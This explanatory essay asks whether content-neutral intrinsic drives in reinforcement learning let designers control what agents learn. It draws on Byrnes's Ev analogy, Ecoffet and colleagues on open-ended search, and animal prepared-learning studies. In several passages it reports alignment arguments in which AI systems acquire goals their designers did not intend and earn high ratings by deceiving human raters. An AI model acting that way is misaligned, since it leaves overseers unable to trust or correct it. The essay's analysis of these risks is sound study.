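# Whether content-neutral intrinsic drives let designers steer what agents learn

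## What is a content-neutral drive, and what would it mean to steer with one?

In machine learning, an intrinsic drive is a reward that a program receives for something about its own learning or ability, such as reaching a situation it has rarely been in, meeting an outcome it failed to predict, getting better at a task, or gaining influence over its surroundings. The idea came from psychology, where researchers in the 1950s and 1960s wanted to explain why animals work at puzzles without being offered food. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first computational version, in 1991.

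Intrinsic drives are typically content-neutral, meaning they reward novelty or improvement whatever the subject. Installing one does not tell a program what to learn about. One argument is that the designer therefore sets only the style of learning, as evolution did with human curiosity, and has no control over what the program ends up knowing and wanting. Whether that follows depends on what counts as control and on what exactly the program learns.

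### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is a system that acts in an environment and changes its behaviour with experience. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, for instance a video game or a room full of objects. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning to which most of this work belongs, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking actions, to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

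r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The r's are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and setting it below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

An extrinsic reward marks a result the designer wants, such as a finished task or a game score. It works well when it comes often. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that an agent acting at random almost never scores, and so has almost nothing to learn from. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reported that most agents of the time averaged close to zero on the game.

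Intrinsic reward fills that gap. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines it as reward that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden properties of the environment. Designers often add it to extrinsic reward. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (Nedergaard and Morales, 2025) writes the sum as the extrinsic reward plus β times the intrinsic one, where β is a weight the designer picks. Without the extrinsic term, the agent's drive is its only source of reward.

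On Baldassarre's account, extrinsic motivation secures something of immediate use, such as food for an animal or the user's goal for a robot, while intrinsic motivation secures knowledge and skills that may be useful later. Hunger returns when the stomach is empty, but interest in a fact tends to disappear permanently once the agent has learned it, unless the agent forgets it.

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, use the example of a child doing homework to distinguish "intrinsic" from "internal", which are easy to confuse. A child who works to escape punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who works because good marks will lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who enjoys the problems has an intrinsic motive. By the same reasoning, a robot that earns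 reward for a full battery has no intrinsic drive, even though the battery is inside the robot.

### Four drives and their formulas

**Novelty** rewards the agent for being where it has seldom been. The standard version is a count bonus:

r = β / √N(s)

N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, and β again sets the size of the bonus. The fourth visit earns half as much as the first, and the hundredth earns a tenth as much. In a large environment the plain count is nearly useless, because an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced it with a "pseudo-count", which they calculate from how much a predictive model's probability for a screen rises after the model is updated on that screen once more. If the probability barely changes, the screen counts as familiar. Count bonuses are still used. *Count Counts* (2025) adds one to the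 training of reasoning language models and scales it so that it does not outweigh the reward for outcomes.

**Surprise** rewards prediction error:

r = ‖x̂ − x‖

Here x̂ is the next observation the agent predicted, x is the observation it received, and the bars stand for the distance between them. A common variant uses the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to x.

**Learning progress** rewards a fall in that error:

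r = eₙ(A) − eₙ₊₁(A)

The symbol eₙ(A) is the agent's error on activity A at time n, and eₙ₊₁(A) is its error on the same activity after it has learned from one more piece of experience. The activity must be the same because error can also fall when the agent switches to something easier to predict. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that first tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to look at a white wall. Its error drops sharply, and a formula that compared errors across the two activities would record great progress, though the robot has learned nothing.

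**Empowerment** rewards being in a position to influence what happens next:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's action in state s, S′ is the state it observes afterwards, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the available actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The formula takes the largest value of I over all choices of p(a), so empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not it uses it. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach with one action. Belikov gives the example of a grid where an agent can move up, down, left or right. From the central cell it can reach four different cells, which makes 2 bits. If a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, a dead end has two possible outcomes, leaving or staying put,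 which makes 1 bit. In a sealed cell the agent can only stay put, which makes 0 bits.

Unlike the other drives, empowerment is not a drive to explore, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*. An agent with plenty of influence over its surroundings already scores well on this measure even if it knows little about them, whereas a curious agent would explore them. They compare empowerment to the feeling that it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

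### What makes a drive content-neutral

A drive is content-neutral when its reward depends on how new, surprising, learnable or controllable something is to the agent, and not on what it is about. Two subjects that are equally new and equally learnable to the agent earn the same reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition of intrinsic motivation requires that the interest of a situation come from comparing pieces of information "independently of their semantics". This excludes any measure that presupposes that a given sensor reports energy or temperature, such as the battery reward above. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* repeats the definition.

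Empowerment is also content-neutral, though it concerns control, while the other three concern knowledge or familiarity. Salge and colleagues say the same formula applies in the same way to money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees, and the sugar around a bacterium.

Nedergaard and Morales argue for a stricter requirement, that an intrinsic reward should ideally depend on the agent's information about the environment but not on how the agent encodes it. They prove that, under their conditions, the reward for a state can depend only on the share of its time that the agent spends there, so the formula cannot specify a subject to learn about.

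A system with a neutral formula can still favor some content, because someone has to decide which signals the formula applies to. Oudeyer and Kaplan allow a drive to use only some of an agent's sensory channels, and one of those channels may report something as specific as whether a face is in view. A robot that earns surprise reward on that channel alone will take an interest in faces, although nothing in the formula refers to faces. Even a drive that treats all subjects equally can lead an agent to learn much more about some than others, because how learnable a subject is depends on what the agent already knows and what the environment offers.

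### A small example with numbers

Suppose an agent can watch a screen that turns black or white at random, repeat a puzzle it has mastered, or practise a puzzle it can learn. In each round it picks one activity, makes 100 predictions about it, and then learns from the results. The surprise reward for a round is the number of wrong predictions. The learning-progress reward is the drop in that number when the agent tries the same activity again.

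The agent gets 50 wrong every time on the random screen, because practice doesn't help it predict a fair coin. It gets none wrong on the mastered puzzle. On the learnable puzzle it gets 40 wrong at first, and each round of practice halves that number, to 20, then 10, then 5. The table shows what an agent would earn by spending all three rounds on one activity.

| Activity | Surprise reward, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Learning-progress reward, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
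|---|---|---|
| Random screen | 50 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Mastered puzzle | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Learnable puzzle | 40 / 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 / 5 |

Once it has sampled all three, an agent with a surprise drive stays at the random screen, because the screen's 50 errors exceed the puzzle's 40. An agent with a learning-progress drive practises the learnable puzzle, because its errors fall by 20 there and by 0 elsewhere, and it continues until there is little left to learn. The starting figures matter. If the puzzle had begun at 80 errors and fallen to 40, the surprise-driven agent would have practised it for one round, then left for the screen with the puzzle only half learned.

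Researchers call the first outcome the noisy-TV problem. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain its source in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* They prove that, for an ideal predictor, expected logarithmic surprise equals the information the agent gains about how its environment works plus the randomness that would remain even if it knew everything about that environment. The random screen offers only this randomness. A reward for learning progress gives nothing for pure noise and disappears as the agent masters an activity. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that in the game Montezuma's Revenge, such a reward shrank as exploration neared its end, then jumped when the agent reached a new area.

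The learnable puzzle could be about chess endings or about picking locks. If the errors fall from 40 to 20, 10 and 5 in both cases, every number in the table stays the same, and so does each agent's choice. From the drive alone, a designer can predict that the second agent will prefer the learnable puzzle to the noise, but not whether it will learn chess endings or lock picking.

The choice between neutral drives can still determine what an agent knows. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes one irreversible choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark, or it can play with the display, which produces digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows.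 They prove that playing is optimal under a surprise reward or empowerment, and also under a count bonus if the scoring period is 64 steps or more. The agent has nothing to learn from the display, but the output is varied and unpredictable, and the agent can partly control it. Inspection is favoured by a reward for information gained about the machine, with later rewards discounted. So a designer who swaps one neutral drive for another can change whether the agent finds out about the alarm. But the designer has not specified an interest in alarms, and in another environment the same swap would affect whether the agent learns some other fact.

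### Three kinds of content, four kinds of steering

"What an agent learns" covers its knowledge, skills and goals. Knowledge is what the agent can recognise or predict, and skills are what it can bring about. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines goals as internal representations of states of the environment that the agent wants and that can guide its actions. An agent can easily gain one of these without another. Oudeyer and Kaplan note that being able to predict a situation sometimes has little to do with being able to change it. Two agents may also do equally well on a test of opening locks, even though one ignores locks once it stops making progress and the other goes looking for them.

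Some agents set their own goals and practise reaching them. The drive to do this can also be content-neutral. In the versions Oudeyer and Kaplan describe, the reward depends on how well the agent is doing at a goal, or how fast it is improving, and not on what the goal means.

Steering covers four abilities:

- **Predicting:** the designer can tell in advance what the agent will learn.
- **Excluding:** the designer can make sure that it does not learn some particular thing.
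- **Aiming:** the designer can get it to learn a chosen thing.
- **Correcting:** the designer can find out what it has learned and change it.

A designer may be able to rule out a behavior, predict what an agent will learn, or correct it during training without being able to do the other two. A designer who removes the lock from the room rules out lock-picking but doesn't know what the agent will learn instead. One who predicts that the agent will learn to pick locks may have no way to prevent it, and one who predicted nothing may still notice the lock-picking in time to train it away.

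Designers often deliberately give up some ability to predict what an agent will learn. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* presents intrinsic motivation as a way to get competent behaviour without strong prior assumptions about which tasks the agent will learn. This makes the agent harder to steer because, as Sigaud and colleagues observe, designers cannot supply a reward for each task in advance when nobody can anticipate the tasks.

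The question is which of the four abilities a designer has over an agent's knowledge, skills and goals, and whether each comes from the drive itself or from something added to it, such as a second reward, a chosen environment or a person monitoring the agent. By definition, a content-neutral drive assigns the same reward to chess and lock-picking whenever their learning curves match, so it cannot by itself aim the agent at one or keep it from the other. The definition still allows a designer who knows the environment well to predict which of the two the agent will find easier, or to correct the result afterwards. The claim that designers cannot control what the agent learns is true only if they lack all four abilities, even with the additions.

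## Why might the designer of a drive not control what is learned?

The case against the designer goes like this:

1. A content-neutral drive is compatible with many different contents.
2. What an agent has learned decides what it can do, and may decide what it wants.
3. A designer who sets only the drive therefore settles neither what the agent can do nor what it wants.
4. Each discovery opens options that the designer never considered, so even a correct forecast of what the agent will learn first is a poor guide to what it will learn later.

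If all of this is right, the designer chooses a style of learning and has no say over the rest.

The two agents with identical learning curves, one studying chess endings and the other locks, support the first premise. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) adds the more general reason that drives for novelty and learning progress push an agent to learn about whatever environment it is in. If the agent is moved to a different environment, it will learn different things with no change to the drive.

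The second premise is that what an agent learns affects what it can do and may also affect what it wants. The first part is obvious, since an agent that has learned to pick locks can open doors that other agents can't. The second part depends on how the agent works. Many agents have a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring, and they choose plans with high estimates. The drive supplies the rewards, but the agent's experience determines which situations and plans the value function associates with them. If an agent has made most of its progress on locks, its value function may come to assign high value to locks themselves, and the agent may keep looking for them after it has stopped getting better at picking them.

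The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about what information to seek. They also doubt that the drive would last. Because curiosity wastes effort on things like useless puzzle games, they think a superintelligence that started out curious might well switch to a "value of information" calculation, which estimates how useful an answer would be for its other goals. The designer would then also lose control of how the agent learns.

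### The story of Ev

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes turned the argument into a story in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Ev is a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on their genes, through their own children or through relatives. She gives them a powerful algorithm for learning within a lifetime and a set of innate drives. Injury hurts, and sugar tastes good, especially to a hungry person. Novelty and beauty are attractive, so that people will explore the land around them. Ev tests a few groups in Africa, adjusts the design, starts the process and leaves. In 2025 she comes back to see how they are doing.

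The drives still work, in that people still like sugar and eat when they are hungry. But the drive to explore the landscape now leads people to explore open-world video games indoors. In Byrnes's example, someone who would once have climbed a hill for the view now plays Zelda. The taste for sugar leads people to ice cream and Coca-Cola. Some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky, and others take Ozempic because they don't like the hunger that Ev gave them.

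Video games are the part of the story most relevant to curiosity. Learning the map of a fictional kingdom satisfies a player's curiosity as well as learning where the water is satisfies a forager's. The drive still rewards novelty, as Ev intended. It served her purpose only because, in the Africa where she tested it, most of the new things within reach were useful to know about.

Evolution did not make people want genetic fitness itself. Byrnes remarks that if they did want it, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. The missing desire mattered little at first, because early humans in Africa who followed their drives behaved in ways that roughly served their fitness. It began to matter once people had built a world where they could satisfy the same drives without increasing their fitness.

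Byrnes intends the story as an analogy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a human can do. He matches the parts of the story to AGI as follows.

| In the story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev | Programmers building AGI |
| Human learning within a lifetime | AGI training |
| Adult humans | Trained AGIs, which also keep learning |
| Ev presses go and leaves for 100,000 years | AGIs figure things out and act without detailed human understanding and approval |
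| Modern humans care about things Ev could hardly have anticipated | AGIs end up caring about things that surprise their programmers |

He invented a designer because he thinks natural selection works too differently from AI training for us to learn much about training from it. In his version, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, and a human lifetime to the training run.

Most of Ev's drives are not content-neutral. A drive for sweet food is about as specific as a drive can be, and it still led to ice cream. The story is therefore weak evidence that neutrality makes a designer lose control. It is better evidence for the last premise, that learners' own discoveries create options nobody planned for, which applies to drives of every kind.

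One objection is that Ev wasn't very bright, and that a more careful designer would have seen much of this coming. Byrnes hopes that programmers will do better, but he points out that the surprises look predictable mainly in hindsight, and that an AGI could have ideas that would never have occurred to its programmers. He attributes another objection to the writers Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, that Ev should be fairly pleased because humans have not gone extinct, still have some children and may one day colonise the universe. Byrnes replies that this depends on what Ev wanted. If people replaced their DNA with some artificial molecule, she might be delighted or appalled, and either reaction would fit the humans she designed, but she would be surprised in both cases. The story therefore illustrates a failure to predict the result, whether or not the result is bad.

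### How discoveries change what there is to learn

A distribution shift occurs when an agent faces different kinds of situations from those in which its designer trained or tested it. The cause is often external, such as a colder climate or the arrival of another species. Byrnes uses the term self-generated distribution shift for a change that the agents bring about themselves, and gives the example of an animal that digs holes and over many generations alters the soil it lives in. Humans have changed their own circumstances faster and more wildly than any other species. They invented hormonal birth control and video games, for example, neither of which existed when Ev ran her tests.

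Byrnes attributes these shifts to a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build further ideas on top of those. He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. He sees no natural end to this process, and thinks Ev would be even more shocked if she skipped ahead another 100,000 years.

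Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) applies a similar idea to intelligence in general. An AI that becomes more intelligent gains new options in the world and probably new ways of thinking. A problem that never showed up when it was less intelligent may then appear, or one that the designer thought a patch had fixed may return.

A curious agent can cause such a shift on a small scale. Suppose the learnable puzzle in the earlier numerical example is the lock on the door of the agent's room. After three rounds of practice, the agent can open the door. It still makes 5 errors per 100 predictions, and another round would earn it a learning-progress reward of about 2.5. In the next room it finds a radio. It initially gets 60 of 100 predictions about the radio wrong, and each round of practice halves its errors. The first round earns a reward of 30, so the agent switches from the lock to the radio. The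 designer's table was correct about the three activities it listed but didn't include the radio.

With two rooms, the designer could have looked behind the door to see what the agent might learn there. Such forecasting fails when nobody can list what lies ahead, which happens once an agent can invent things as well as find them. A novelty drive makes forecasting harder because it rewards the agent for going where it has not yet been, which may well be somewhere its designer never tested it. An agent rewarded only for finishing a task in the first room would have no reason to open the door.

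### Three levels of incentive

Ev's intentions, the drives she installed and the things people now want are three separate things. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, draw the same distinctions for what they call open-ended search. These are algorithms, often modelled on evolution, that keep producing new and varied results instead of converging on a fixed target. They distinguish three levels:

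- The **ideal objective** is what the designer hopes to get, including that it does no harm.
- The **explicit incentives** are the pressures that the designer actually writes into the algorithm.
- The **agent incentives** are whatever the resulting agents pursue, if they are agents that can themselves learn.

In their main example, they treat evolution as if its ideal objective were beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, and the agent incentives include hunger and sexual desire. A robot with a programmed drive has the same three levels. Its designer may want it to know its way around a warehouse (the ideal objective) and reward it for learning progress (the explicit incentive). The trained robot may then follow the forklifts around because it kept getting better at predicting their movements (the agent incentive).

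The reward function may not match the designer's intentions, and the agent's learned values may not match the reward function. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes uses "outer alignment" for a match between intentions and reward function, and "inner alignment" for a match between reward function and learned values. A curiosity drive weakens outer alignment from the start because it rewards the AI for satisfying its own curiosity, which is not what the designer ultimately wants it to do. Byrnes writes that such a drive makes safety problems worse.

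Ecoffet and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the indirect link between the designer's incentive and their goal. A designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, so the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. When the goal is for an open-ended system to produce intelligence, the incentive is only a "speculative hypothesis" about what might lead there. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a system to a regulator of an economy or an organisation that allocates research funds. A research funder can influence which discoveries people make, but it can't order a particular one.

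Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on how well indirect control works. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to solve a problem did great ecological damage without solving it, and an attempt to increase honey production gave rise to "killer bees". One difference between the foxes and the toads is that breeders chose the parents of every generation of foxes, while nobody could keep choosing among the toads once they had spread. Ev's humans were in the same position as the toads. The only firm conclusion Ecoffet and colleagues draw from these cases is that people should be humble about predicting the effects of interventions in complex ecologies.

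Ecoffet and colleagues also do not regard every gap between the levels as a fault. They think that nearly everything of moral worth depends on people's freedom to examine the desires evolution gave them and pursue something else, such as justice or intellectual work. A designer who hoped for a good general intelligence might therefore want agents to outgrow their explicit incentives, but may not be able to make this go well.

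### The missing premise

The argument so far shows that a content-neutral drive does not determine what an agent learns. The designer may still be able to determine it, just as a driver determines where a car goes even though the engine does not.

Suppose a designer gives two identical agents a learning-progress drive, then puts one in a room that contains only a chess set and the other in a room that contains only a lock. The designer can predict that the first will learn about chess and the second about locks. The drive favors neither subject, but the designer chooses what each agent learns by choosing its room.

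To rule out cases like this, the argument needs a further premise, that **the drive is the designer's only means of influencing what the agent learns**. The four numbered premises could all be true of a designer who has a great deal of control, but the conclusion follows once this one is added.

If the same drive leads to different knowledge in different environments, designers can change what an agent learns by changing its environment, which they often choose. This counts against the conclusion that they don't control what is learned. They would have less control if the differences came from chance. Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the effects of chance from those of the environment. Researchers would run an open-ended system for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.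 If the copies ended up much the same, the outcome would depend mostly on things a designer can set. If they ended up very different, a designer could choose both the drive and the starting environment and still be unable to predict the result.

Few people would defend the missing premise if asked directly. Ecoffet and colleagues say that the designer of an open-ended system specifies both its incentives and the environment or conditions in which it unfolds. Byrnes defines the alignment problem as giving an AGI the intended motivations through "appropriate code, training environments, and so on".

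*The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, quotes an interview with the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton said that people design only the learning algorithm for a neural network, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". He went on to say that the algorithm produces a network by interacting with data. Developers have a large say in what data they use, so Hinton's remark does not establish that they lack control over what is learned.

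In Ev's story, the premise becomes true only because she leaves. Before leaving, she exercised control by picking the drives, choosing a test environment and adjusting her design after watching people live there. She did none of this for the next 100,000 years. Byrnes grants that programmers can stay and supervise, as the AI researcher Quintin Pope and others argue, but he doubts that supervision will keep up.

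That doubt suggests a weaker and more plausible premise, that the designer has other means of control but they are insufficient or stop working as the agent learns. Self-generated distribution shift is one reason to believe this, because the designer who chose the room controlled what the agent learned only while the agent stayed there. Logic alone can't settle whether the premise is true. It may hold for one method of control and fail for another, and it is much less plausible for an agent that stops learning when training ends than for one that keeps learning unobserved by its designer.

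### Why the argument is stronger for goals than for knowledge

Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs, and training then corrects them. A robot that believes a door opens inwards, for example, will push it, fail to get through, and have a chance to learn better. This doesn't happen with a goal that produces good behaviour in the test cases and bad behaviour elsewhere. If a robot wants to collect door handles when its designer wanted it to deliver parcels, it gets no such lesson, because the handles come off just as it expected.

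Soares makes the same point in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), comparing competence to a well that many kinds of training slide into because they all teach similar lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. In this picture, the system's goal can still vary, and nothing pulls it as strongly towards what the designer wants. Soares predicts that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it trained in while its good behaviour breaks down. This is the "sharp left turn" in Byrnes's title.

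Surprise and learning progress, two formulas for curiosity, both compare what the agent predicted with what it then observed, so an agent that follows either drive keeps collecting evidence against its own mistakes. This applies to skills as well as knowledge, because the agent can observe whether its attempt to open a lock worked. But neither formula compares the agent's goals with the designer's, so neither drive by itself corrects a difference between them.

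A designer can therefore predict something about an agent's knowledge without controlling it. Two capable agents that study the same lock should learn the same facts about it, and the designer can check their answers against the lock. But the designer can't predict from this which subjects an agent will study. In the thought experiment by Viteri and colleagues, the agent that plays with the display doesn't find out whether the alarm will ever ring, and nothing corrects that omission. So the original argument still applies to knowledge, but only to the choice of subject.

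An agent that knows exactly what its designer intended may still not share that goal, because knowing the designer's wishes doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to act on them. Byrnes borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive and tell us that they created us but made a mistake, and that we were supposed to eat our children. Even if they could prove it, we would understand what they had wanted and refuse to do it.

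If a capable agent replaced its curiosity with value-of-information calculations, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it would study whatever helped it reach its goals. A designer who did not control those goals would then also lose control over what the agent studied.

Unlike the physical world, people can correct an agent's goals by judging its behaviour and rewarding what they like. Yudkowsky objects that people are a less reliable check than the physical world. Human raters make systematic errors, and an agent can earn a high rating by deceiving them, whereas a lock works the same way for everyone who tries it.

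Others think goals may be the easier part. Byrnes summarises an argument by Beren Millidge and Pope that people usually find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could likewise apply them to abilities that nobody has yet. Byrnes agrees that this would work if the AI were robustly motivated to do what people want, but doubts that the motivation would survive as new discoveries repeatedly changed the AI's concepts and options. Both sides assume that the preferences come from people, whereas an agent with only a content-neutral drive would have no objection to making the plague.

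## Did evolution fix only a style of learning?

The comparison with evolution treats human curiosity as a real example of a content-neutral drive, on the assumption that natural selection gave people a general way of learning and left the subject matter open. There is evidence against this assumption. Many animals learn some connections much more readily than others, apparently because of their species' history rather than their own experience. Psychologists call this prepared learning.

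### Rats, tastes and sickness

In the most famous experiment on prepared learning, Garcia and Koelling (1966, *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*) let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. They then made some rats ill with radiation or lithium and gave others electric shocks to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the rats' reactions to the taste alone and to the light and noise alone. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise.

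This crossover rules out some simple explanations. If rats just noticed tastes more than lights, both groups would have avoided the taste. If illness were just a worse punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both the taste and the light more strongly than the shocked rats did.

The experiment had no control groups, as the psychologist Michael Domjan points out. Shock might make rats wary of any light or noise for a while, and illness might make them wary of any taste, without the rats learning a connection. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) reports that both effects exist but soon fade. Rats shocked five minutes before the test showed no such wariness.

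He and his student Van Miller then designed an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. Each rat experienced one pairing, such as a light followed by a shock, and received the other punishment a day later, so that every rat in the comparison had been both shocked and ill. Four days later, the rats almost entirely avoided a taste that had preceded illness or a light that had preceded shock. Rats given the opposite pairings, taste with shock or light with illness, showed no sign of having learned them.

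Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020), in *Sinking In*, nevertheless argue that Garcia and Koelling's result has not held up. They cite experiments in which rats learned to avoid flavours paired with shock when the delay between flavour and shock was longer, and others in which rats learned to avoid cues other than flavour that were paired with illness. They think rats learn all these connections in the same way but express them differently. A rat that expects nausea makes a disgusted face and one that expects pain freezes, whatever the cue.

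Domjan had already noted in 2015 that rats learned to avoid tastes paired with shock only under conditions very different from those in the experiments on selective learning. The evidence also conflicts on whether ill rats learn to avoid a place associated with a light or sound. Rats can probably learn these unusual pairings, but less readily, especially from a single experience. Even on the account Heyes and colleagues prefer, rats are born with different responses to nausea and pain, which is more than a style of learning.

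### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

People often fear snakes and spiders but rarely fear guns or electrical sockets, though these are at least as likely to have hurt them. Such fears could come from folklore. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, avoided that problem by studying 22 laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake.

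They filmed two other monkeys reacting fearfully to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the film so that exactly the same behaviour seemed to be a response either to a smaller toy snake or to artificial flowers. Each observer watched one version over 12 sessions. Before and after, the experimenters measured how long the observer took to reach over the toy snake or the flowers for food, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing or clutching the cage.

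The monkeys that had watched the snake version became slower to reach over the snake and more distressed by it. Those that had watched the flower version still reached over the flowers without hesitation. A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, and the observers learned to fear only the crocodile.

In a related experiment, monkeys learned to use the flowers as a signal for a reward about as quickly as they learned to use snakes, so the flowers were not simply hard to learn about.

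Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, attribute such results to an evolved fear module, a dedicated brain circuit that reacts automatically to ancestral dangers and is hard to influence by conscious thought. Heyes and colleagues think a bias in attention is enough to explain them. If snakes hold an animal's attention, the animal has more chances to connect them with something bad. They note that infants' heart rates fall more when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, a sign of attention rather than fear. They also report that studies have rarely found that people learn to fear snakes faster than harmless objects.

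The reward experiment counts against this account, because a snake that holds attention should also be a better signal for food. But that task was quite different from watching a frightened monkey, so the comparison isn't decisive. Whether the bias is in attention or in learning, the monkeys were more ready to learn about snakes than about flowers before they had any experience of either.

### What infants notice and what they have to learn

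Human infants also have built-in interests. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, who wrote the story of Ev, cites evidence that the human brainstem directs newborns' attention to faces and speech sounds. Heyes and colleagues add that infants are especially interested in hands, particularly moving ones.

Infants are interested in faces and hands from early on, but they learn the skill of imitation slowly, through experience with other people. Psychologists long believed that newborns could imitate facial expressions and gestures. Heyes and colleagues describe a study in Brisbane that tested more than 100 infants on nine actions at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The infants did not perform any of the actions more often after seeing it than after seeing something else.

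Language shows why selection might build in an interest and leave the details to learning. Heyes and colleagues describe a simulation in which learners reproduced according to how quickly they learned a language's features. When the language stayed the same for 500 generations, the population evolved genes for its particular features. When the language changed much faster than the genes, those genes became a handicap because they prepared learners for a language no longer spoken. Real languages do change that fast. Hindi, Danish and Welsh diverged from a common ancestor within about the last 10,000 years. The demands of hearing and producing speech have changed far less, so selection could adapt the ear and tongue to them.

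Selection can also make learning faster. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated this with neural networks that learned which attributes belong to which plants and animals. Networks that did well after training had offspring, which inherited the weights their parents had before training. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before any training, but they mastered it in 148 rounds, compared with 1,597 for networks with no such ancestry. Because they were learning the same task that had guided selection, they may have evolved a readiness for that subject rather than a better general style of learning.

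Heyes and colleagues conclude that selection has mostly specialised perception, attention, motivation and movement. They find no convincing evidence that it has specialised the central processes of memory and inference, though they acknowledge that the rat studies can't rule this out. If they are right, "evolution fixed only a style of learning" is roughly true of those processes. But drives belong to motivation, where they do find built-in content.

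### Why genes cannot specify most subjects

Genes can build in only certain kinds of content. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner asks how genes could make people afraid of death. The genes would have to build a circuit that responds when a person thinks about death. But each brain learns its concept of death, and the genes contain no information about which neurons will represent it.

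Turner argues that such concepts don't always form in about the same place, because the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit wired to detect the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in them, yet blind people care about others. He now puts the chance that genes have direct access to several mental events of this kind at about 3 percent.

Signals from the senses are different because they arrive by routes fixed in advance. Turner doesn't object to an inborn circuit that takes input from the eye, detects a cute face and produces a reward. A fairly simple detector could pick out snakes, faces or nausea, but not genetic fitness.

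Several readers replied that simple detectors can influence more of what an animal learns than Turner suggests. One gives the example of imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns to follow its parent. An inborn circuit needs only to detect something large that moves and stays nearby. In normal conditions that is almost always a parent, and the chick then learns to recognise the parent in detail. If the chick sees a human or a glider first, it will attach to that instead. Another reader argues that older systems for regulating the body give genes another way to influence learning. The sight of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off an ancient fear response, and the brain learns to predict and avoid whatever triggers that response.

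Turner accepts this account of imprinting but points out that it relies on things the animal can directly sense. He doubts that anyone has found a comparable signal for an idea such as "this person is cheating me". Both sides therefore allow genes to influence what an animal comes to care about. How well imprinting works depends on how closely the animal's surroundings resemble those in which the detector evolved.

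### A learning system and a steering system

Byrnes's model of the brain combines general learning with specific drives. What he calls the learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex. Its output is useless at first and improves through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. It produces some reactions by itself, such as goosebumps, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

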